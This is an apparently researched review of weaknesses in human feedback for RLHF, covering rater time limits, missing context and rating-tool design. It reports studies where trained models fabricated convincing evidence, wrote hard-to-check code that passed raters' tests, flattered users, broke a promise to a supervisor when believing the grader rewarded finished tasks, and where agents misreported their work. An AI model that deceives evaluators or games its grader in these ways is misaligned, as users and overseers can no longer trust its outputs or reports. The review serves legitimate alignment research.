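In a reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write test cases. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit and either answered the reading questions or wrote an average of 34 tests per program.

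Wen and colleagues collected these verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one trained on Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

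| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

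Correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

The trained reading model fabricated evidence more convincingly and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The original had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own few tests, which the code passed. In one case they approved a program that passed 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was easy to read and its mistake easy to find.

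Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with each other at 0.63 but with actual correctness at only 0.49. If evaluators had made mistakes independently, the verdicts of any two would have correlated at about 0.24, the square of 0.49. They agreed far more than that, so they must often have made the same mistakes, which averaging over more evaluators wouldn't remove.

### What survived a replication

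Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they set out to build on the experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. It scored each argument using only the question and the two answers, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was correct.

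Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on something else in the set-up.

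Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that truncation is common in popular training software, and said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point is partly convincing, since the evaluators had the passage and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. But the original paper never mentioned the choice, and a rater with three minutes can still look something up in the passage, unlike a reward model that never sees it.

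Chandna and colleagues replicated only part of the original experiment. They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the training on programs, where they found milder cuts that affected roughly a third of the problems. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating the original experiment as evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF. Their objection seems right for the reading task.

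That dispute doesn't affect the evaluators' error rates from before RLHF. Experienced readers who had access to the passage and money at stake approved more than 40% of the original model's wrong answers. A three-minute judgment about a long document is therefore poor evidence of correctness, regardless of the effects of later training.

### Ratings from everyday use

Hardly any studies outside the laboratory have asked users for a second rating. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to collect one. It prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation on six scales, including accuracy, relevance and trust, and follows up after a related event. For example, if someone who asked about travel destinations later receives a booking confirmation by email, the extension prompts them to say whether the conversation influenced their decision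 and whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downwards. Participants attributed the changes to checking other sources or reviewing their options, not simply to the passing of time. The change in trust has a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence with eight people and six scales. The extension's data also don't show whether a booking was connected to the chatbot. The study shows that the method works and suggests a direction for the change, but it doesn't establish how large the change would be among users in general.

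Much larger datasets of thumbs ratings exist, but they lack a second rating made once the outcome is known. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to look for "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

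Nobody knows what happened after most of these conversations, so the finding is about risk, not outcomes. It may also mean that some people like being told what to do. But Sharma and colleagues found some users who sent messages the AI had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

OpenAI used such signals both to train and to test the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It believes that the reward based on thumbs ratings and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The results looked good, and OpenAI relied on them even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because thumbs ratings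 had helped to cause the flattery, a test based on them was unlikely to expose it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), concedes that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

A chatbot can learn to write persuasive text without representing who will judge it. Later in training, some models may also act on their beliefs about the grader (whatever process scores their outputs). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the user and a model that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically whenever the same output would satisfy both.

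The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards a compact style of Python code and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then writes compact code more often than the second, the grader's preference is affecting the model's code more than the users' preference is, and the difference between the two rates measures how much more.

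They applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model favored the grader more in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the increase was clear on short Python tasks but small and mixed on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

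In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave better in that condition, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted finished tasks.

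These documents offer only indirect evidence about preference labels, because the grader was an automated program that scores code rather than a human rater, and all four stages came from one training run. But a reward model trained on preference labels is also a grader. A model that had learned to seek high scores from it would have an incentive to improve whatever raters see and neglect the rest, which could lead more deliberately to what the previous section called deceptive inflation.

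### How much of the outcome is on the page?

Liang and colleagues assume that, in many settings, the value of a response lies in its consequences and not in its text. One could object that much of what people ask for isn't like that. Someone who laughs at a joke has already had the outcome, and nothing that happens later will show that the joke wasn't funny. The same goes for a short poem that a reader wanted for its own sake. In such cases a label given on the spot is the right measurement, and a later one might be worse because the reader will have partly forgotten the text.

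This seems correct, so findings from the shop shouldn't be applied to every preference label. The point is weaker when the text is written for a particular purpose. A wedding speech, for example, has to please the guests, who may not share the rater's taste. A rater who reads one poem also can't notice that the model writes nearly the same poem for everybody. None of the studies above tested poems or jokes, so the gap there is unmeasured, but it is unlikely to be large.

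Tasks can be sorted by how much of the outcome a reader could check from the text and whatever came with it.

| Task | What a reader can check on the page | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Joke or short poem | whether this reader enjoys it | how other readers take it |
| Short calculation | every step, given the skill | very little |
| Summary of an attached document | everything, given time to read the document | very little |
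| Program | readability and obvious errors | whether it works, including on unusual inputs |
| Factual answer or product recommendation | clarity and plausibility | whether the claims are true |
| Draft of a personal message | the wording | the reply, and whether the sender stands by it |
| Travel, career or fitness advice | whether it fits what the user said | what happens when the user acts on it |
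| Emotional support | how it feels to read now | its effect on the user's beliefs and relationships |

A task's position in this table limits how large the gap can be, but its actual size also depends on factors such as the rater's time and the model's honesty. Wen and colleagues' reading task belongs near the top, with the summaries, but evaluators still did badly because they had only three minutes. Product recommendations are lower down, yet ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight hardly changed when participants learned the outcome, because the chatbot was honest.

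When raters judge programs or factual claims, the information they lack already exists. Someone could run the code or look up the television's resolution, so a better rating tool could close much of the gap between ratings given on the spot and judgments made later. When raters judge advice, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so a developer has to wait for it or simulate it.

Personal messages fit the table badly because no fact was missing from the page. Users could read every word of the drafts they later regretted sending, but their view of the message changed once it had gone out under their name. This problem is probably greater for emotional support, because the response can change the person who rates it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that labels from single sessions favour agreement and reassurance even when these worsen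 longer-term outcomes. It cites reported cases, including a user who slept and ate less over days of encouraging conversation, but does not measure how such users would have rated the same responses later.

The later judgment is not always better. Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately avoid treating either of a user's two ratings as the correct one. Luck played no part in the simulated shop, because a television either had 8K resolution or did not. But sound career advice can be followed by a rejection, and reckless advice by a job offer, so someone who rates the advice after hearing from the employer is partly rating the employer's decision. This luck averages out over thousands of labels, but the influence of persuasive responses on ratings given on the spot does not, because it pushes every rating in the same direction.

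## What happens when a transcript is cut or context is left out?

Someone who rates travel advice before the trip cannot know how the trip will go. But often the missing information already exists, and the rating tool or the training software leaves it out. This happens in four common ways, which cause different errors.

| What is missing | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the episode | a two-second clip of a robot | Raters guess what comes next, and the developer treats their choice as a judgment of the clip alone |
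| The source or earlier turns | a summary without the article | Raters reward text that reads well and miss omissions and contradictions |
| Tool calls and other work | an agent's final report | Raters give credit for work that the agent skipped, botched or got right by luck |
| Part of the text, from the reward model only | a long response cut to fit a length limit | The reward model attributes the choice to whatever text remains |

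When a length limit affects only the reward model, the rater may have read everything and given a sound label, but the training data no longer contains the passage that decided the choice.

### What raters add to a short clip

Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare short stretches of longer episodes, known as segments. Like most later work on such tasks, they assumed that raters compare **partial returns**. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it, so anything before or after the clip counts for nothing. The main alternative is **regret**, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible choices. In a task without chance events,

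regret = best total possible from the start − (partial return + best total possible from where the segment ends)

The two can disagree even in a task as simple as driving a delivery van to a goal. The reward values in this example come from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues. The van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for a coin it can collect only once, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45.

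| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| What the van does | makes three moves away from the goal and takes a coin | makes three moves towards the goal |
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best that can still follow | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

If raters go by partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% will choose A. If they go by regret, it predicts that more than 99% will choose B.

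A developer who assumes the wrong one will misread the labels. Suppose raters judge by regret, but the developer fits rewards as if they judged by partial return. The developer could fit the labels perfectly with rewards of 0 for a move towards the goal, −2 for a move away, and −1 for a move away that collects the coin. A van trained on these rewards would still drive to the goal. But the rewards reflect which moves are good in this one layout, not what raters value, so if someone moved the goal, the van would still head for the old location. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this misreading.

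In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested which assumption describes people better. They recruited participants online and taught them to drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. Hitting a sheep deducted 50 points and ended the episode. Participants learned the rewards as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

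Regret predicted raters' choices better than partial return did. Its average penalty, calculated as in reward model training, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. When the researchers held the difference in partial return constant, raters also tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position, so they did consider what would happen after the clip ended.

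But the advantage is modest. These penalties mean that the actual choice had a typical probability of about 57% under regret and 54% under partial return, so neither assumption predicts individual choices well. Participants also knew every reward and could see the whole map. Someone who watches a clip of unfamiliar software has much less information for guessing what comes next.

With about 180 or more labels, training under either assumption led to near-optimal driving, but with fewer labels, the regret assumption did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return method, and without those pairs it did worse than a van that moved at random.

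They also proved that partial returns can leave out information the developer needs. Suppose we add 2 points to every step in the coin example. Segment A now earns 4 points and segment B earns 3, so the gap is still 1 point and the predicted choices stay the same. But each move now earns a point instead of costing one, so the van does best by never arriving. If raters did compare partial returns, the developer could not learn whether the van should hurry or wander from any number of labels on segments of equal length.

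### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends, which a rater may doubt. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and far worse for one that makes mistakes. Raters who watch the same clip of the car on the cliff road can therefore judge it differently because they disagree about how well the car will drive after the clip ends.

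To test this, Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in every video, but in each pair it drove more quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. Before seeing the pairs, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The study is good evidence that beliefs about ability can change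 labels on identical clips, but it provides little evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary labelling.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that such beliefs affect training. The agent had to cross a grid with two cliff squares, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. When it moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated rater who expected no errors led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels from a rater who knew the true error rate. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates, but at 10%, labels from the rater who expected no errors did better.

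Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models compares single responses, where partial return and regret largely coincide. The two differ again when raters judge one turn of a long conversation or one stage of an agent's task. A clarifying question, for instance, is useful only because it makes a better answer possible, and the rater has to imagine that answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that training raters or rewording the question can push people towards judging by either partial return or regret.

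### The same text with and without its context

The clearest experiments on missing context come from machine translation and predate today's chatbots. In 2018, researchers reported that a system had matched professional translators on Chinese news articles, based on raters' scores for isolated sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that showing sentences in isolation hid the difference between machine and human translations. They hired professional translators to compare the two on the same test set, both as single sentences in random order and as whole articles.

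Some of the translators also saw the Chinese original and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. When they compared single sentences, they preferred the human translation in 86 of the 189 comparisons that had a winner, which was not a significant difference. When they compared whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, which was a significant difference. Other translators saw only the English and chose the better text. They preferred the human translation for both sentences (62% to 38%) and articles (69% to 31%).

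Showing raters whole articles exposed inconsistencies in the machine translations. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name could seem acceptable in a sentence on its own. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a cultural festival had one name in one sentence and became the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. The system translated each sentence separately, so showing raters one sentence at a time hid the mistakes the system was most likely to make.

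Only four translators answered each question, and their agreement was weak. Unexpectedly, translators who couldn't see the Chinese original favoured the human version more strongly than those who could. Läubli and colleagues suggest that native speakers of Chinese may have preferred the machine's more literal translations. Leaving out the source therefore changed what raters were judging, rather than simply making them worse at it.

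Translation researchers later adopted displays with more context. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compares two designs from the field's yearly evaluation campaigns. When the entire document stayed on screen, raters spent up to 68% more time on a segment but agreed more about whole documents. They rarely changed an earlier rating, even when the tool allowed it, so raters probably need to see the context when they first judge a segment.

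But raters may not use the source even when it is on the screen. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people score news summaries from 12 systems on a scale from 1 to 5. In one task, raters saw only the summaries and scored how much they liked them. In another, they also saw the article and scored how well each summary covered the article's important information. The systems' average scores in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.926 (the maximum is 1). Both sets of scores also rose with summary length (correlations of 0.83 and 0.88).

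Some of this match is legitimate because longer summaries usually cover more, and averages can agree even when scores for individual summaries do not. But among four raters examined more closely, a rater's score without the article predicted the same rater's score with it (0.40) better than other raters' scores with the article did (0.19). Raters' own tastes apparently affected their scores more than the article did.

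Some tools leave out the source on purpose. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a dataset of rated summaries, raters see only the summary when they judge whether it is comprehensible and grammatical. They also see the article when they judge whether the summary's claims are supported and whether it captures the main ideas. This seems sensible because raters have what they need to answer each question.

A tool could also show just the relevant passages of a long source. *LongEval* (2023) tested this by highlighting parts of the source for people checking long summaries. The highlights had almost no effect on accuracy, agreement or speed, and annotators said reading the entire document was critical. They found highlights less useful when the source did not support a claim at all. Unsupported claims are what a checker most needs to catch, but the source has no passage to highlight for them.

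### Chatbot answers without the user's situation

The closest modern test, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), varied what raters knew about the person asking. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether that person has high blood pressure. The study used language models to write follow-up questions and answers that supplied such details. People and AI judges then compared pairs of responses with or without these details. The chatbots had written the responses without them, so only the display changed.

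| Chatbots compared | People, without context | People, with context | AI judges, without context | AI judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

*Percentage of questions on which the majority preferred each chatbot; the rest were ties.*

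Adding context changed the AI judges' winner in two of the pairs and broke a near-tie in the third. It never changed the winner among human judges, although Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9 and ties became more common. People saw only 100 questions per pair, so differences of a few points mean little.

With context, raters also justified fewer of their choices by style, tone, length and similar features. Part of this change may be due to a checklist, because raters in that condition first had to check each response against every detail about the user. Those details were plausible but invented, so the study doesn't show how often raters without context would have disagreed with the people who really asked.

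Leaving out the user's situation seems to have changed how strongly human raters preferred a chatbot, and why, more than it changed which chatbot won. This is still a problem for a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons rather than the final ranking.

### Work that stays off the screen

An AI coding agent may read many files, run tests and abandon several attempts before it submits a change. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), the usual review screen shows only the changed lines and the agent's description of them.

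Raters who see only the final result can't tell whether it came from a sound process or from luck. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 10.7% of the successful runs had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing checks. A label based on the code alone rewards a careless run as much as a careful one, even though carelessness that did the user no harm this time may cause a failure on the next task. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that an agent can also pass an automatic check while misreporting the state it left the work in.

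Mistakes can also be hard to see in the final output. In a user study for *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent left out a necessary connection between two steps. Participants had trouble noticing this from the output, but the gap was visible in a diagram of the workflow. People with the diagram also remembered more of the agent's major steps than people who saw only the chat.

Full transcripts would give raters the missing context, but they are slow to read. Raters judged the early robot clips in seconds, whereas annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, took about 20 minutes per transcript on customer-service tasks and 30 minutes on data-science tasks. At $50 an hour, the rate paid to annotators for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, each transcript would cost about $17 to $25 to read, and a preference label requires two.

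The length of a transcript also affects how well people grade it. *AgentLens* calls grading these transcripts by hand "exhausting and error-prone". It reports an impression from informal trials that an AI judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another, but it gives no figures. Agreement among tired readers is also a low standard for the judge to meet.

Some projects divide annotation between AI and people. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each complete transcript and decided the final labels. *Counsel*'s annotators saw the transcript next to the errors an AI judge had flagged. Both designs make the reading manageable, but they also show annotators an AI's opinion, which may lead them to look harder at the steps it flags than at the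 others.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tells annotators to judge only what appears in the log and to assume nothing about actions they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters nearly the same instruction about video clips. The rule makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't recover what the log leaves out, so an agent that left no trace of a bad action would benefit from it.

### Do people catch errors when they can read the record?

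In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people work with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though people could inspect each step and intervene. In another task, a participant read in the log that there were three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

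Twelve more people then judged tasks that the agent had already finished. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the most process-oriented of the three summaries tested. A sensible plan can still have a step that goes wrong, and a summary of the plan leaves that step out. In a final study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The studies were small, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

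A model's written reasoning can persuade people without being a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The 25 people who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while the 25 who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 64.5%. A summary of the reasoning made little difference, with another group of 25 accepting 58.5%.

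Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures show that it mainly increased acceptance of correct answers. With the reasoning on screen, people accepted 76% of correct answers, up from 61%. The share of wrong answers they accepted, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose only from about 53% to 55%. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped people recognise correct answers but not reject wrong ones. This pattern is tentative because there were fewer than 100 judgments of each kind per group.

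A rating tool for agents should therefore distinguish the agent's account of its work from records the agent did not write, such as test output. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking web agents, notes that users can verify an agent's summary only by going back to what it did, but that complete logs can overwhelm them.

### When only the reward model gets the cut text

Training software usually limits how much text a model can take in, and it drops part of any longer response, often the end. Suppose two answers are identical until one makes a dangerous mistake near the end, and a rater prefers the other for that reason. If the software cuts both answers before the mistake, the reward model receives two identical texts and a label marking one as better. It has to give them equal scores, so it learns nothing from that comparison.

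The problem is worse if the openings differ slightly, because the reward model can then reduce its penalty by scoring responses on that difference, such as a more confident first sentence. This is useful if confident openings tend to come with better endings. Otherwise, a few such rows add noise, and many can train the model to reward confidence that doesn't predict a better ending.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy reward models lose when they train on only the first part of each response. They kept the original labels, cut both responses in each pair by the same proportion, and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent for four training datasets.

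| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 67.1 |

Half of each response was usually enough to train the reward model, and with the RLHFlow data it worked better than the whole response. But accuracy in some categories changed a lot, which the overall scores don't show. Cutting the Skywork responses in half lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. Qi and colleagues think cutting removes noise. If so, the reward model was learning something misleading from the later parts of these responses.

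A response that starts with the right plan tends to end well, so its opening can predict a judgment that the rater based on the whole text. The experiment therefore cannot show that raters make up their minds early. Average accuracy can also be high even if predictions fail in the cases where the ending matters most, such as a sound argument with a wrong conclusion. Qi and colleagues warn that training on cut data may improve test scores while moving models further from human values.

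Unlike a proportional cut, a fixed length limit leaves short responses whole and removes the endings of long ones, so the reward model may compare a finished answer with an unfinished one. The limit can also affect the source text, as it did with the stories in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

No published experiment on modern RLHF labelling appears to have given some raters complete chatbot responses or agent transcripts and others shortened versions. Such an experiment could compare the resulting labels and the models trained on them. The work on translation, summaries and robot clips makes an effect likely, but developers can't use it to predict how many labels would change at a given cut.

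Labels that researchers collect from everyday life have the opposite problem: the model may receive more text than the person judging it read. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts from sources such as upvotes, paper acceptances and newspapers' most-read lists. These judgments record which texts people rewarded, without anyone being asked to compare two texts. Someone who clicks on a headline helps put the article on a most-read list before reading any of it, and someone who upvotes a long story may have stopped after the first paragraph. Spangher and colleagues screen for influences from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted, but an upvote doesn't show how far the voter read.

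## Do controlled changes to the rating tool change the labels?

A rating tool can influence labels even when every rater sees the same complete text. Its designer decides how to word the questions, which one comes first, and whether people answer with a score, a tick or a choice between two items. To measure the effect of these choices, researchers randomly assign raters to different versions of a tool and compare the labels. If the groups' labels differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the tool.

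### One screen or two

The most thorough experiment of this kind used tweets rather than chat. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but each person used one of five versions of the tool. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet received three sets of labels in each version. Raters judged one tweet at a time, so these are not preference labels.

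| Version | How raters gave the two labels | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on one screen, ticking all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | on two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | on two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

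The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some raters may have ticked only one box when both applied. Seeing the two categories together may also have made raters think harder about the difference between them. The hate speech button always came first on that screen. Kern and colleagues regret not adding a version with the buttons reversed, and without one they cannot separate these explanations.

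Raters also found more hate speech when the tool asked about it first, whether the questions came tweet by tweet (B against C) or in blocks (D against E). Kern and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The gap between B and C is less certain than the others because the reported t-statistic, 5.93, looks too high. A gap of 1.4 points between two sets of about 9,000 labels would normally give about 2.

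The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model common in text classification. They tested all the models on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. On offensive language, the model trained on version A scored 77.2%, and the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. On hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

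These figures understate how much the models' predictions differed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the offensive-language predictions of models B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with those of model A at only 0.68 to 0.75. The gap was smaller for the raters' majority labels, which agreed at 0.70 to 0.74 among versions B to E and at 0.63 to 0.66 with version A. Training seems to have averaged out much of the random disagreement between raters, making the effect of the single screen easier to see.

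Kern and colleagues did not run any version twice with fresh raters, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement about individual tweets came from the tool and how much from asking three different people. The overall shares don't have this problem because each is based on about 9,000 labels. None of the five versions was clearly the best, and the researchers suggest using several when collecting both training and test data.

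The order of the items may matter as well as the order of the questions. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who scored several highly subjective texts in a row and then became stricter about what counted as subjective. The paper cites other reports of order effects, including a 2024 hate speech study led by Jacob Beck, one of Kern's co-authors. If each rater gets a different random order, these effects add noise without favouring any particular text.

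Adding a step to the task can also shift labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed a step meant to bring their lived experience into the task, and a control group of 44 did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029). Their labels for the same text also varied more, although having more raters per text would explain some of that.

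### What the question asks

Unlike Kern, who rearranged two questions without changing them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question itself in some experiments and what raters knew when they answered it in others. They used the delivery-van task, in which a rater can judge a short path by its partial return (the reward collected on it) or its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible choices). The experiments tried to make raters use whichever measure a developer assumes they use, whereas the usual remedy for a poor assumption is to look for a better one.

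All participants first learned the same reward values and were then randomly assigned a version of the tool. Any difference in the labels between versions should therefore reflect how people turned those values into choices, not what they valued.

In the first experiment, the tool displayed the partial return beside each path for 39 people and the regret for 43, with no instruction to use the number. Another 42 people saw no number. Each display moved labels towards the quantity it showed. Developers could not use these displays in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn from the labels.

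The other methods are practical. In one, the researchers taught raters to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and collected their labels. In another, they changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked the other groups "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret.

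The table shows whether each change moved labels towards its target, and whether rewards learned from those labels led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. The researchers judged the driving comparison by eye from plotted curves.

| Change to the tool | People per group | Labels moved towards the target? | Learned rewards improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
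| Number beside each path | 39 to 43 | yes for both (p < 0.01) | yes for both |
| Training, then labels on the same task | 10 | yes for both (p < 0.01) | regret yes; partial return no |
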